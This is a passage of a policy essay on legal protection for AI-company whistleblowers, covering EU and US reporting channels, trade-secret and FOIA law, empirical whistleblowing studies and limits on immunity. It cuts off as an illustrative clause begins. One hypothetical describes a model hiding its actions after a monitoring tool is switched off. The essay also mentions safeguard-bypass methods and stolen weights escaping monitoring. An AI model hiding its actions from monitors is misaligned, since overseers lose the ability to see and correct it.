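The EU AI Office opened its whistleblower tool on 24 November 2025. People with a professional connection to a developer can submit documents in any official EU language and answer follow-up questions anonymously through a secure inbox, according to the European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool*.

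The Office has promised more than any of the American recipients. eucrim reports that the Office acknowledges a report within seven working days and decides within fourteen whether the case falls within its powers. Feedback follows within three months, or six in exceptional cases. According to AIWI's *EU AI Office Whistleblowing Channel Announced* (2025), three dedicated staff members receive all the reports and need the insider's consent before giving identifying information to anyone else. AIWI helped draft the channel's policies, so it isn't a neutral judge, but it admits that it can't verify how well the protections work in practice.

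An insider has to choose the right form, because the AI Office's two other complaint routes both require a name, according to PPC Land's *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems*. On the route for businesses that build on another company's model, the accused company can also see the file to defend itself. If the tester's scores became evidence in a formal case, the company might recognise their source even without a name.

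Insiders can use the tool to report breaches of the AI Act, as well as activities that could endanger health, fundamental rights or public trust. They can therefore report conduct that is dangerous but lawful, though the retaliation protection described earlier still depends on EU law.

The Office can also act on some dangers without proving a breach. Under Article 92 of the AI Act, it may evaluate a general-purpose model with systemic risk to investigate the risk itself. If the evaluation raises a serious and substantiated concern, Article 93 lets the Commission ask the developer to reduce the risk. The Commission can also ask the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model, and can fine a developer that refuses. These powers would be well suited to the tester's memo if the company sells the model in Europe. They would be much less useful for a specialised biology model that the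 Commission hasn't designated as a systemic risk.

| Recipient | What it can do if the company has broken no law | Deadline for answering the insider | Published figures on insider reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| California Attorney General | Ask questions and forward the report | None | None yet; annual reports start in January 2027 |
| California OES | Very little; its process is for incidents | None | None; its annual report will cover incidents only |
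| Federal bodies | Test models by agreement, demand information or hold hearings, depending on the body | None specific to AI | None known |
| EU AI Office | Evaluate a systemic-risk model and request its restriction or recall | Seven working days to acknowledge, usually three months for feedback | None in its description of the tool |

An insider in California can use the EU tool too, but choosing this better-equipped recipient means giving up the DTSA immunity.

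### Keeping the secret in government hands

The federal Trade Secrets Act, 18 U.S.C. 1905, makes it a crime for a federal employee to disclose trade secrets learned through official work, unless another law authorises the disclosure. The penalty is a fine, up to a year in prison, or both, plus mandatory dismissal. The Act applies whether the secret came from the company or from an insider. In *Chrysler v. Brown* (1979), the Supreme Court held that a company can't sue under the Act but can ask a court to review an agency's decision to release its information.

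The Act applies to officers and employees of the United States, so it probably doesn't cover members of Congress who receive a report. The Constitution also protects members from lawsuits over what they say in legislative proceedings. A senator could therefore read the tester's scores aloud on the Senate floor without risking a trade-secret claim.

Journalists and competitors can request federal records under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA). Exemption 4 lets an agency withhold trade secrets and confidential commercial information "obtained from a person". The Supreme Court held in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader* (2019) that commercial information is confidential at least when its owner customarily keeps it private and the government receives it under an assurance of privacy. The tester should therefore mark the memo confidential and ask for that assurance in writing.

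Protecting the tester's name can be harder than protecting the scores. FOIA has a strong exemption for confidential sources, but it covers only records compiled for law enforcement purposes. An office that tests models but has no enforcement role might have to rely on the personal privacy exemption, and a court would then weigh the tester's privacy against the public interest. Agencies also commonly notify a business before releasing its confidential information, so that it can object. The lab could learn from that notice that somebody had sent the scores.

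The federal Trade Secrets Act doesn't cover California officials, but SB 53 exempts incident reports, developers' internal risk assessments and covered employees' reports from the state's Public Records Act. If the tester sends the memo to the Attorney General, a competitor can't obtain it through a records request. If the tester mistakenly sends it to OES, the exemption may not apply, because the memo isn't an incident report and OES isn't a recipient the whistleblower chapter permits. A report from an engineer who isn't a covered employee may also fall outside the exemption, although other exemptions in the Public Records Act might protect it.

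### When the government must pay for disclosing a secret

Officials may decide that the public needs to know about the danger. The leading case on what disclosure could cost the government is *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), in which Monsanto, a chemical company, challenged a federal pesticide law. To get permission to sell its products, Monsanto had to give the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) health and safety data that it had spent more than $23.6 million producing. The law let the EPA use some of this data when it considered competitors' applications and disclose some of it to the public.

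The Supreme Court held that a trade secret can be property under the Fifth Amendment, which requires the government to pay for property it takes. Whether the government had taken Monsanto's property depended mainly on what the company could reasonably expect when it submitted the data:

- Before October 1972 the law contained no promise of secrecy, so disclosing data from this period was not a taking.
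- From then until September 1978 the law let companies mark data as trade secrets and forbade the EPA to disclose them. Breaking that promise could be a taking.
- After September 1978 the law told companies how the EPA could use and disclose their data. Monsanto accepted those terms in return for permission to sell its products, so it had no claim.

Even for the middle period, Monsanto could seek compensation but could not stop the disclosure.

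The tester's case differs because the company never gave the scores to the government. It also received nothing in exchange, since an American developer needs no federal licence to release a model. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the Supreme Court stressed that Monsanto had received a benefit, a licence to sell dangerous chemicals, and refused to treat ordinary sales of raisins as a similar benefit. A law that merely announced that officials may publish insiders' reports might therefore not remove the government's duty to pay compensation.

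A footnote in *Monsanto* helps the government, however. The Court explained that if disclosure reveals a product's harmful effects and customers stop buying it, the lost profits are not a taking of a trade secret. Only the loss of an advantage over competitors counts. Suppose the regulator publishes the tester's whole memo, and the company loses $50 million in sales because hospitals no longer trust it and another $5 million because a rival copies its evaluation method. On the Court's reasoning, the company could claim only the $5 million. The regulator could avoid most of that claim by publishing the warning without the method, which would also give less help to someone trying to bypass the safeguards.

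### Aviation's reporting system

On 1 December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning didn't reach TWA's.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a reporting programme in 1975, but pilots were reluctant to confess mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences. NASA, which doesn't regulate airlines, agreed to receive the reports instead, and the Aviation Safety Reporting System began in 1976. It has since received more than two million reports, including roughly 100,000 a year in recent years.

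Experienced pilots, controllers and other specialists read the reports. They can call the reporter to clarify details, and NASA then removes names and other identifying information. It returns the part of the form with the reporter's name as proof of filing. NASA sends warnings about urgent hazards to the FAA and others who can act on them, but it can't order anyone to fix a hazard. It also adds many of the anonymised reports to a public database.

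The FAA has promised not to use these reports in enforcement, except for information about accidents and crimes. It also gives reporters limited relief if it learns of a violation from another source. The FAA can still record the violation, but won't impose a fine or suspend the person's licence if:

1. the violation was inadvertent;
2. it did not involve a crime, an accident or conduct showing that the person is unqualified;
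3. the FAA has not found the person in violation during the previous five years;
4. the person can prove that they filed a report within 10 days of the violation, or of when they knew or should have known about it.

A pilot who misreads a chart and strays into restricted airspace can therefore keep flying if they report it in time. This protection doesn't cover a pilot who enters deliberately to save fuel, or one whose mistake causes a crash. NASA passes reports of accidents and crimes to the authorities with the reporter's identity.

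### Sharing cybersecurity threats

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 addresses companies' reluctance to share information about attacks. A bank that discovers a new kind of malicious software may fear that customers will sue it for sharing their data, or that a regulator will use the warning against it. Under the Act, courts must promptly dismiss lawsuits over sharing that follows its rules. To be protected, the bank must remove personal information it knows is irrelevant to the threat, then send the data to the government through an approved route.

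A bank that shares threat data keeps its trade-secret protection for that data. The data is exempt from disclosure under FOIA and its state equivalents, and regulators can't use it to take enforcement action against the bank's lawful activities. A 2025 California bill cites several of these protections as background to the state's own cybersecurity rules.

The Act expired on 30 September 2025. Congress revived it in November 2025 and, in early 2026, extended it to 30 September 2026. That date has passed, so a company should confirm that Congress has renewed the Act before relying on it for data shared in December 2026. Data that companies shared while the Act was in force stays protected.

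### What AI insiders could borrow from these systems

The most useful idea from aviation is to separate the office that receives reports from the one that punishes people. An AI insider who has also broken a rule, for example by turning off a monitoring tool by mistake, would be more willing to report the problem to an independent technical office than to a prosecutor. Having experts read the reports would also help. So would a receipt that proves the date of a report, particularly if the company later fires the insider and claims it had decided to do so before the report.

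Aviation's anonymity is harder to copy. A report about a confusing runway sign could come from any of thousands of pilots, but the tester's memo could come from only four people. NASA can also remove an airline's name and still publish a useful lesson about the sign, but a regulator can't stop a company from releasing a model if the receiving office has removed the names of the company and the model.

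The larger difference is that these systems protect people from the regulator rather than from their employer. The FAA's promise limits only what the FAA does to a pilot. It doesn't stop an airline from firing the pilot, so Congress passed a separate whistleblower law for airline workers. The AWPA borrows that law's procedure. The tester has little to fear from the regulator, and relief from government penalties would not stop the company from firing or suing the tester.

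The cybersecurity Act's protection against lawsuits mainly covers companies that decide to share their own data. Its definition of a private entity includes employees, so a security engineer who reported stolen model weights against the company's wishes could try to claim the protection. But the Act leaves existing contracts in force, so the company could still sue over the NDA. The tester's biology scores don't count as threat data under the Act because they don't describe an attack on a computer system.

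Its limit on regulators would even work against the tester. A bank shares threat data on the understanding that officials won't use it to regulate the bank, whereas the tester sends the memo because they want officials to do something about the company. The rule on prompt dismissal is still worth borrowing. *Unum* showed how long an insider with a good claim to immunity may wait for a ruling, and a similar instruction to judges could end some of those cases much sooner.

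## Evidence on whether legal protection leads people to report

Supporters of stronger whistleblower laws assume that people report more when they stand to lose less by reporting. Researchers have tested this mostly on corporate fraud and workplace safety, where they can count court cases and complaints. Their results suggest that reducing the risks to people who report and offering them rewards both increase reporting. The results also show that workers have rarely won cases under at least one law meant to provide strong protection.

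### The claim that whistleblowers surface 40% of fraud

Ganz and Koch call whistleblower protections "extremely effective" on the grounds that these protections uncover 40% of fraud in other industries, compared with 16.5% for internal audits. They cite a 2018 law-review article, Katyal's *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, which attributes nearly 40% of initial fraud detections to employee tips, citing a 2017 newspaper article.

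The figures almost certainly come from ACFE's *Report to the Nations on Occupational Fraud and Abuse* (2016). ACFE, an association of fraud examiners, collected 2,410 cases that its members had investigated. Tips first exposed 39.1% of them, internal audits 16.5% and management reviews 13.4%. Katyal gives the same figures for audits and reviews. But ACFE counted tips from anyone, including customers and suppliers. Employees provided 51.5% of the tips, so employee tips exposed about 20% of the cases, or roughly a quarter if every anonymous tip came from an employee.

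Later editions give similar results. ACFE's *Occupational Fraud 2024* (2024) gives the share of frauds detected after a tip and the share of tips that came from employees. For 2026, Folsom Local News' *84% of fraudsters show at least one behavioral red flag* (2026) gives the first figure, and CFO Brew's *Employees are your best defense in the fight against fraud* gives the second.

| ACFE edition | Frauds first exposed by a tip | Tips that came from employees | Frauds exposed by employee tips (first figure × second) |
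|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 39.1% | 51.5% | about 20% |
| 2024 | 43% | 52% | about 22% |
| 2026 | 43% | 55% | about 24% |

ACFE also studies fraud in which people enrich themselves by misusing their employer's resources. A typical example is a clerk who pays fake invoices to a friend. The company is the victim and usually wants to hear about it, whereas the tester's company already knew about the biological-weapons problem and released the model anyway. We can therefore learn little from the 40% figure about how often people report their own company's decisions. It also can't show how legal protection affects reporting, because ACFE didn't compare employees who had protection with those who lacked it.

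ACFE found that tips exposed 47.3% of frauds in organisations with reporting hotlines and 28.2% in those without. This is some evidence that a good channel helps, but organisation size may explain part of the difference, because large organisations are more likely to have hotlines and also detect a larger share of their frauds through tips.

### Job protection under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act

*Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2009) is a better study of who exposes fraud. Dyck, Morse and Zingales took shareholder lawsuits against large American companies from 1996 to 2004 and removed the weak ones, which left 216 alleged frauds. They then read about 800 news articles per case to find out who exposed each fraud first. Of the frauds that the company's own management or board did not reveal, employees exposed 17%, auditors 10% and the SEC 7%.

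The Sarbanes-Oxley Act began protecting whistleblowers in 2002, in the middle of this period. The employees' share of detections then fell from 18% to 13%, and Dyck and colleagues found no evidence that the protection had encouraged people to come forward. They suggest that keeping a job is a small benefit to someone whose colleagues shun them, and is worth nothing if the company goes bankrupt.

I think this result is weaker than it looks because it measures employees' share of the frauds exposed, not how many they exposed. Auditors became much more active after the accounting scandals of 2001 and 2002, and their share rose from 6% to 24%. That increase alone would have cut the employees' share from 18% to about 15%, even if employees and everyone else had exposed as many frauds as before. Several other reforms took effect at almost the same time, and the study covers only about two years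 after the Act.

A simpler reason the Act may have disappointed employees is that those who complained of retaliation usually lost. Moberly's *Unfulfilled Expectations* examined every Labor Department decision from the Act's first three years, more than 700 in all. OSHA, which investigates these complaints first, resolved 361 and found for the employee in 13, or 3.6%. Administrative judges then reviewed 93 of OSHA's decisions and found for six employees, or 6.5%.

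Most of these employees lost before anyone decided why their employer had acted against them. OSHA rejected about two-thirds of cases, and judges rejected 95%, on legal grounds such as a missed deadline or an employer that the Act didn't cover. A third of the employees who lost before a judge had missed the 90-day deadline. When judges considered whether the report had contributed to the punishment, employees won 55.6% of the time, though there were only a handful of such cases. OSHA found for employees in 10.7% of the cases where it considered the same question, and Moberly concludes that it tended to misapply a burden of proof that was meant to favour employees.

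An investigation by the Center for Public Integrity (2011) found that the success rate later fell. From 2002 to May 2011, OSHA found merit in 21 Sarbanes-Oxley complaints and dismissed 1,211, a success rate of 1.7%. Congress doubled the filing deadline to 180 days in 2010, too late to help most of these complainants.

These rates leave out settlements, which can give an employee money without a finding that the employer broke the law. Employers have a reason to settle the strongest claims against them, so the cases that reach a decision may be weaker than average. A low success rate also can't prove that the Act had no effect, because if fear of the Act stops a manager from firing someone, there is no complaint to count.

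AI legislation could easily repeat the problem that Moberly found. A tester with excellent proof of retaliation can still lose under SB 53 if a judge decides that the danger doesn't meet the definition of a catastrophic risk. Under the AWPA, a tester with equally good proof could lose by missing the 90-day deadline for complaining to the Labor Department.

### What happens when losing a job costs less

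Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2020) studied large increases in unemployment benefits rather than a whistleblower law. Higher benefits make dismissal less costly for workers. After benefits rose, workers filed more safety complaints with the regulator, which also found more violations and imposed more penalties. The effect appeared mainly at firms where retaliation was more likely, for example because relations with employees were poor. This pattern is consistent with workers having kept quiet for fear of dismissal.

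This is fairly good evidence of cause and effect, because governments don't normally raise unemployment benefits in response to hazards at a particular factory. But the same policy would have little effect at an AI company. An extra $200 a week is a quarter of the pay of someone who earns $800 a week, but less than 2% of the median pay that engineers at Anthropic report, which is roughly $10,700 a week including equity. To have a similar effect on AI insiders, a policy would have to replace lost equity.

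Unemployment benefits also arrive sooner than the usual whistleblower remedies. A dismissed worker can normally collect them within weeks without proving retaliation. Under SB 53 or the AWPA, the tester would first have to win a case or persuade an official or judge to order temporary relief. A modest, nearly certain payment may do more to reassure people than double back pay several years later.

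Fear of dismissal is only one obstacle to reporting. Heese and Leonelli (2025) write in *The Effects of Regulators Press Releases on Employee Whistleblowing* that employees are often unaware of regulators' whistleblowing programmes or unsure that the regulator will investigate. If the tester doubts that anyone at the Attorney General's office can understand the scores, a stronger ban on retaliation won't remove that doubt.

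### Financial rewards

The evidence for rewards is stronger than the evidence for job protection. Under the federal False Claims Act, a person who exposes fraud against the government can receive 15 to 30% of the money it recovers. These rewards are most often available in healthcare, where the government pays many of the bills. Dyck and colleagues found that employees exposed 41% of frauds in healthcare and 14% in other industries. The difference remained when they accounted for how heavily an industry was regulated and how many layers of management its companies had.

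The sample includes only 27 employee whistleblowers across all industries, and healthcare may differ from other industries in ways the researchers couldn't measure. Three whistleblowers whose cases had settled received $35 million, $35 million and $70 million, far more than the roughly $2 million in equity that Kokotajlo risked at OpenAI. A much smaller reward, such as $50,000, might not have had the same effect.

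Legislators would find it hard to copy this system for lawful hazards. The False Claims Act rewards people with part of the money the government recovers from a company that cheated it. If the tester's company has broken no law, the government recovers nothing, so the reward would have to come from public funds or a levy on AI developers.

Some people may report without a reward. Katyal describes an experiment by the legal scholars Yuval Feldman and Orly Lobel, who asked about 2,000 employees to predict what they and others would do under different legal rules if a company cheated the government on a construction contract and put the public at some risk. Money had more influence when the misconduct seemed minor. When people found the misconduct morally offensive, a duty to report could be enough, and offering money could even be counterproductive.

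Helping someone build a biological weapon is among the most offensive kinds of misconduct, so the tester may already want to report it. But the employees in the experiment were predicting what they would do in an imaginary case, with no job or equity at stake. The imaginary company was also breaking the law, and people may feel less sure about objecting to something legal.

### Immunity from lawsuits

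None of these studies isolates the effect of immunity. Sarbanes-Oxley bans retaliation, unemployment benefits replace some of the income lost after dismissal, and the False Claims Act provides rewards, but an employee covered by all three could still face a trade-secret claim. Katyal expects the DTSA immunity to encourage reports about AI systems but offers no data on whether it has.

If people report more when dismissal costs them less, they will probably also report more when they no longer risk paying damages, though this argument is indirect. The size of the effect would depend on whether insiders know about the immunity and trust it. After *Unum*, a careful lawyer would have to warn them that they might spend months in court before a judge applied the immunity.

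The DTSA immunity is hard to study because it took effect nationwide at once, leaving no state without it for comparison. It also protects confidential reports, which outsiders can't count. Researchers could compare employees whose contracts contain the required notice of immunity with those whose contracts don't, although companies that omit the notice may differ in other ways. An experiment like Feldman and Lobel's would be easier. All participants would read the same story, but only half would read that the law protects them from a lawsuit.

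Individual cases can't replace such a study. Christopher Wylie, who had worked for the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica, risked liability under a nondisclosure agreement when he revealed that the firm had harvested about 50 million Facebook profiles. Katyal calls him one of the few technology whistleblowers to take that risk. His case shows that people sometimes speak without immunity, but nobody knows how many others with similar knowledge stayed silent.

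### Whether protection produces weak reports

Companies may fear that a danger test would lead to many baseless reports. None of these studies compares the quality of reports under danger tests and violation tests, so this fear is largely untested. New York would be a good place to test it, because researchers could compare reports from before and after the state adopted its danger test in 2022.

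The existing evidence on weak reports concerns incentives other than legal protection. Dyck and colleagues checked whether the large rewards in healthcare had led to more frivolous lawsuits, and found that a smaller percentage of lawsuits were frivolous there than in other industries. This offers limited reassurance, because they counted only shareholder lawsuits that a court dismissed or that settled for under $3 million, which would not normally include an employee's baseless report to a regulator.

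The study of unemployment benefits is more helpful because violations and penalties rose along with complaints, so at least some of the additional complaints must have been sound. The proportion of weak ones could still have increased. If 100 complaints lead to 40 violations and 150 lead to 50, the regulator finds more violations even though the success rate falls from 40% to 33%. For a catastrophic hazard, finding more violations would usually justify handling more weak complaints.

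When OSHA dismissed 1,211 complaints under Sarbanes-Oxley, it was deciding whether the employees had valid retaliation claims, so the dismissals don't show that their original reports were weak. An employee who accurately reported a fraud would still have lost if they filed the retaliation complaint on day 91, one day after the deadline then in force.

An office with enough qualified staff can manage large numbers of reports. NASA's aviation reporting system, for example, handles roughly 100,000 a year. An AI office would probably receive far fewer, though each might take much longer to check.

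### Employees at AI companies

There is much less evidence from AI companies. No one appears to have published a survey of whether a representative sample of their employees trust the reporting channels or fear retaliation.

A voluntary survey would be hard to interpret. Suppose 100 of a company's 4,000 employees answer, and 60 of them say they fear reprisal. The survey result would be 60%, but the true figure for the company could be anywhere from 1.5% to 99%, depending on the people who didn't answer. Worried employees might be more likely than others to answer a whistleblower organisation's survey, or less likely if they thought the company could identify them from their team and job title.

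People's behavior provides a little more evidence. All four signatories of the 2024 "Right to Warn" letter then working at OpenAI stayed anonymous, and one plausible reason is the company's exit agreements at the time. In the study by Dyck and colleagues, 37% of the 27 fraud whistleblowers concealed their identity. Of those who gave their names, 82% (about 14 of 17) said their employer had fired them, forced them out or significantly changed their duties.

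Those 14 accounts are allegations, and allegations like these are hard to classify. For example, OpenAI dismissed a safety executive in January 2026, weeks after she had objected to a launch. The company accused her of sexual discrimination, which she denies. A researcher might record the case as retaliation if they looked only at the timing, or as a dismissal for misconduct if they accepted OpenAI's accusation.

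The timing is consistent with retaliation, but people who raise objections can also lose their jobs for unrelated reasons. It would help to know when OpenAI received the discrimination complaint, whether the people who decided to dismiss her knew about her objections, and how the company had treated other managers facing similar accusations.

A court might never reach those questions, because her objections might not qualify for protection under section 1102.5 or SB 53. She could then lose as most of Moberly's complainants did, without anyone deciding why OpenAI dismissed her.

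So far, far too few AI insiders have spoken publicly to say how often doing so ends their careers. With more cases, researchers could at least measure what happens to them afterwards, as Dey, Heese and Perez Cavazos did for people who had sued under the False Claims Act. In *How Costly is Whistleblowing?*, they used court records, a professional networking site and background checks to trace the careers, finances and social lives of up to 1,168 people.

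## Where immunity should end, and how a clause could be drafted

If Congress extended immunity to reports of lawful hazards, it would have to decide which reports to exclude. Each exclusion gives a company something to allege in a lawsuit, so a vague one could deter honest testers as much as people who steal trade secrets.

### False reports

Hardly anyone wants to protect deliberate lies. If the tester knowingly reports a score of 7 out of 100 to a regulator as 70, the company may have to delay a product over an invented danger. Knowingly making a material false statement to a federal agency is already a crime punishable by up to five years in prison, and an immunity clause shouldn't change that.

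A company can accuse an honest tester of lying, and any technical memo may contain mistakes. Wilson, Gibson and colleagues (2025), in *Whistleblower protections for AI employees*, want the law to protect people who make honest mistakes, because officials would otherwise miss some real dangers. The exception for false statements should therefore cover only those the insider knew were false, and the company should have to prove that knowledge.

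One lie shouldn't remove immunity from the rest of the report either. If the tester reports the scores accurately but invents a quotation from the chief executive, the company should be able to sue over the quotation but not over the scores.

### Taking more than the report needs

Courts have dealt with this problem mostly in discrimination and fraud cases, where employees copied company files to prove their claims.

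Kathleen Niswander, the claims adjuster in the Sixth Circuit case *Niswander v. Cincinnati Ins Co* (2008), had joined a lawsuit accusing her employer of discriminating against women. Her lawyers asked for any documents that might help. She had none about unequal pay, so she sent them emails about her own performance and some customers' claim files, which she hoped would remind her of times when her supervisor had retaliated against her. The company fired her for breaching its privacy policy.

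The court upheld the dismissal because Niswander knew the files were irrelevant to the pay claim. It would have analysed the case differently if she had reasonably believed they supported that claim. The company had also sued her for conversion, but the trial court ruled in her favour and the company didn't appeal, so she owed no damages.

According to the Ohio Employer Law Blog (2008), the court considered how the employee obtained the documents, who received them, what they contained and why she handed them over. It also considered the employer's privacy policy and whether she could have preserved the evidence without breaking that policy.

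The employee did better in the New Jersey Supreme Court's *Quinlan v. Curtiss-Wright Corp.* (2010). Joyce Quinlan, a human resources executive, believed that the company had promoted a less qualified man over her because of her sex. She copied more than 1,800 pages from files she could open as part of her job, including some with colleagues' salaries and Social Security numbers, and gave them to her lawyers. The company fired her after her lawyers used the man's performance appraisal, which was especially helpful to her case.

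The court restored the jury's verdict that the dismissal was retaliation. It said the company could have fired Quinlan for copying the appraisal, but not for her lawyers' use of it in the case. One of the court's seven factors was an employee's reason for copying a document instead of describing it to her lawyers so they could request it. Wilentz's *What Can Employers Do About Document Theft?* (2018) explains that finding a document during normal work helps the employee's case, while snooping helps the employer's. Mondaq's *New Jersey Supreme Court reinstates jury verdict on retaliation claim* points out that this approach gives employers no definite rule about when they can fire someone. Employees also have no definite rule about what they can copy.

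Courts are least likely to excuse bulk copying that an insider cannot justify, as *Cafasso v. General Dynamics* shows. Mary Cafasso copied 11 gigabytes of company files after learning that the company was eliminating her job. The files included communications with lawyers, other companies' trade secrets and a patent application under a government secrecy order. The Ninth Circuit upheld the company's contract claim because she had not justified taking so much.

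Charles Erhart, an internal auditor at the bank BofI, copied files that he said related to specific violations he had reported to regulators. He also emailed one file to his mother for safekeeping, and said he feared the bank would destroy evidence. The bank sued him for breaching his confidentiality agreement, among other claims. In *Erhart v. BofI* (2017), a federal judge in San Diego held that public policy might excuse the breach and left for trial the question of whether his copying was reasonable. A jury awarded him $1.5 million in 2022, more than six years after he sued the bank.

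The tester's memo compares well with all four cases. The tester found the scores during ordinary work, every score bears on the danger, and only an official receives them. The company's best argument would be that the tester could have described the scores and let the official request them.

That argument is weaker when the hazard is lawful than it was in Quinlan's case. Her lawyers could demand documents from the company through the court, but a regulator with no power over the release may be unable to demand them. An immunity clause should therefore protect material that the insider reasonably believes the official needs. If the memo also contains a revenue forecast, the tester should lose immunity only for the forecast.

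### Unlawful access

An employee who satisfies one of these balancing tests can still face criminal charges. In *State v. Ivonne Saavedra*, which the New Jersey Supreme Court decided in 2015, a clerk sued a school board for discrimination, and her lawyer handed over documents she had taken from its files. The state alleged that she had taken 367 confidential student records, including 69 originals, and a grand jury charged her with theft and official misconduct.

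Saavedra argued that *Quinlan* protected her, but the court said that *Quinlan* concerned retaliation and gave no immunity from prosecution. She could still argue at trial that she honestly believed she had a right to the documents. A clause that protects a tester only against the employer's lawsuits would likewise leave the tester open to prosecution.

Congress shouldn't protect every way of gathering evidence. If it did, an employee with a vague suspicion could search colleagues' accounts for months. But excluding anything obtained through a crime would be too broad. California's computer-crime statute covers copying data without permission, and few companies give permission to copy files for a regulator. A tester who copied scores from a folder they used every day might lose immunity for that reason alone.

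A better clause would deny immunity for *entering* an account, computer or room without permission, and protect necessary copying from anywhere else. This would sometimes leave evidence of a danger out of reach, because a company that wants to hide bad results will probably restrict access to them. The insider could still tell an official which folder to ask about.

### Model weights and methods of attack

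A stolen copy of a model's weights lets the thief run the model without the company's monitoring. The weights of a trillion-parameter model, stored at two bytes per parameter, take up two terabytes, about 180 times as much data as Cafasso copied.

Officials rarely need a model's weights to understand a warning. If the office wants to repeat the tester's experiment, it can ask the company for access to the model. An insider who thinks the company will refuse, or delete the model before anyone can examine it, should report where the weights are and why they might disappear, so that officials can try to have them preserved. This may fail, but immunity for copying weights would also create a serious danger.

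A method for bypassing safeguards is harder to exclude from immunity, because it may be the best evidence that the safeguards don't work. An insider could safely give the method to an office with technical staff and a secure inbox, but it shouldn't go to every agency that might receive a warning.

### Privileged, classified and export-controlled material

A company needs to be able to ask its lawyers frankly whether a release is safe or legal. If insiders could send the lawyers' answers to the government, companies might stop asking. But a company could also send every alarming test result to its lawyers and claim the results are privileged. In *Upjohn v. United States* (1981), the Supreme Court explained that attorney-client privilege protects communications with a lawyer, not the underlying facts. A tester should therefore be free to report the scores from the evaluation system, but not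 a company lawyer's email discussing them.

In-house lawyers have less freedom to disclose. California's professional rules let a lawyer reveal a client's confidences to prevent a *criminal* act that is likely to cause death or serious injury, so a company lawyer who learns of a lawful hazard can't rely on that rule. Changing it would be a large reform of legal ethics, and an AI immunity clause is probably the wrong place for it.

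AI companies work for the military and intelligence agencies, so an insider's report may contain classified information. If an insider sends classified test results to an ordinary regulator, people without security clearance may see them. The clause should therefore protect classified reports only when they go to someone authorised to receive them. Inspectors general already receive reports of this kind within the intelligence agencies.

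Excluding all export-controlled material from the immunity would be a mistake, because export rules can cover technical information about dangerous pathogens that an official may need to judge the tester's memo. Giving this information to an American official inside the United States is normally not an export, but sending it to a laboratory abroad is. If the clause protects only reports to American recipients, it does not need to change the export rules.

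### The insider's own misconduct

An insider who reports a danger may have helped create it. Suppose an engineer switches off a monitoring tool to meet a deadline and later reports that the model has been hiding its actions. The engineer shouldn't escape responsibility just by reporting first, but people in that position often know the most about the danger.

Bradley Birkenfeld, a banker who exposed how the Swiss bank UBS helped Americans evade tax, went to prison for his part in the scheme. The Internal Revenue Service later paid him $104 million for his information. The law can therefore encourage a report without excusing what the reporter did earlier.

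An immunity clause should protect the engineer from liability for sending the report, but not for switching off the tool. Congress could also bar prosecutors from using the report itself as evidence against the engineer, as Australia does for some reports under its Corporations Act. Prosecutors could still bring a case with other evidence. The bar would probably reassure engineers more than a promise of leniency, but it could complicate prosecutions, so it belongs in a separate provision.

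### Rivals and foreign governments

The main commercial objection to a broad immunity, raised by LawAI, is that a law protecting every disclosure about advanced models would let a company obtain a competitor's weights and research methods by hiring one employee with access to them. If a developer spends $500 million on a new training method and a rival can get it for a $5 million salary, companies have less reason to pay for the research.

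An overly broad immunity could realistically protect trade-secret theft. Anthony Levandowski downloaded thousands of files from Google's self-driving car project before he left to start a company that Uber soon bought, and he pleaded guilty to trade-secret theft in 2020. Under such an immunity, an engineer in his position could claim to have warned the new employer about a dangerous technology.

Wilson and colleagues reply that there are few examples of whistleblowers harming companies by revealing trade secrets, and that in those cases the secret was part of the wrongdoing. Theranos insiders, for instance, revealed that its blood tests didn't work. This record is only partly reassuring, because the present law punishes people who leak secrets, and people might behave differently under a broad immunity.

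Restricting immunity to confidential reports to officials answers most of the objection. An engineer who sends a safety report to an agency and gives the same files to a new employer would be immune for the first disclosure and liable for the second. The company could also demand the return of copies that the engineer no longer needs for the report.

The same restriction would exclude foreign governments, even friendly ones with good testing laboratories, because Congress can't control what they do with the information. An insider might reasonably prefer the UK's AI Security Institute to an American agency with no virologists, but the agency could ask the institute for help while keeping some control over the secret.

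### The dispute over public disclosure

In July 2026 the AI Whistleblower Initiative published two documents that disagree about whether to protect insiders who go to the press. The guide by Ganz and Koch rejects protection for public disclosure as unprecedented in American law, but the AWPA amendments by Gitau and colleagues, including Ganz and Koch, would provide it as a last resort. The guide's objection therefore seems to be more about what Congress would accept than about whether the idea is good.

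The claim about precedent is correct for most private employees. In *Tides v. Boeing* (2011), the Ninth Circuit held that the Sarbanes-Oxley Act did not protect two auditors who gave information to a newspaper, because the Act protects disclosures only to the recipients it names. Federal employees have more freedom. Robert MacLean, an air marshal, told a reporter in 2003 that soon after a hijacking warning, the government was cancelling overnight missions. The government fired him, but the Supreme Court ruled in 2015 that no law had specifically prohibited his disclosure.

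Gitau and colleagues argue that without this protection, an insider must either stay within official channels, even useless ones, or lose all protection by going public. They would protect public disclosure in any one of three situations:

- the insider has reported internally or externally, and nobody has taken adequate action within a reasonable time;
- the insider reasonably believes that there is an imminent and serious danger to the public;
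- the insider reasonably believes that reporting would be futile or would lead to retaliation or the concealment of evidence.

They exclude classified information but not trade secrets. They also suggest that protecting public warnings could be an alternative to burdensome regulation, since companies could innovate freely while insiders could still alert the public.

These conditions are looser than "last resort" suggests. An internal *or* an external report satisfies the first, so an insider whose manager does nothing could go to a newspaper without telling an official. The third applies to anyone who reasonably fears retaliation, which probably includes most people who would consider reporting.

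Disclosure to the press is also hard to reverse. In *Ford Motor Co. v. Lane* (1999), a federal judge in Michigan refused to order a website owner to stop publishing confidential Ford documents, because the order would violate freedom of the press. If a newspaper published the tester's method for bypassing the safeguards, a court could not make it secret again.

Congress could settle much of this dispute by setting separate rules for firing and liability. It could forbid companies to fire someone for a public warning that reveals no trade secrets, provided an official has first had a fixed period to act. It could reserve immunity from liability for confidential reports. The tester could then tell a journalist that the company had released a dangerous model, but not hand over the scores. This compromise would fail if officials ignored the memo and nobody believed the tester without the evidence.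 It still seems better than immunity for publishing material that could help an attacker, at least until Congress has tried a well-staffed confidential office.

### An illustrative clause

The following illustrative text does not come from any bill. "Insiders" are an AI developer's current or former employees, contractors, advisers and outside evaluators, including organisations that test or audit AI systems.

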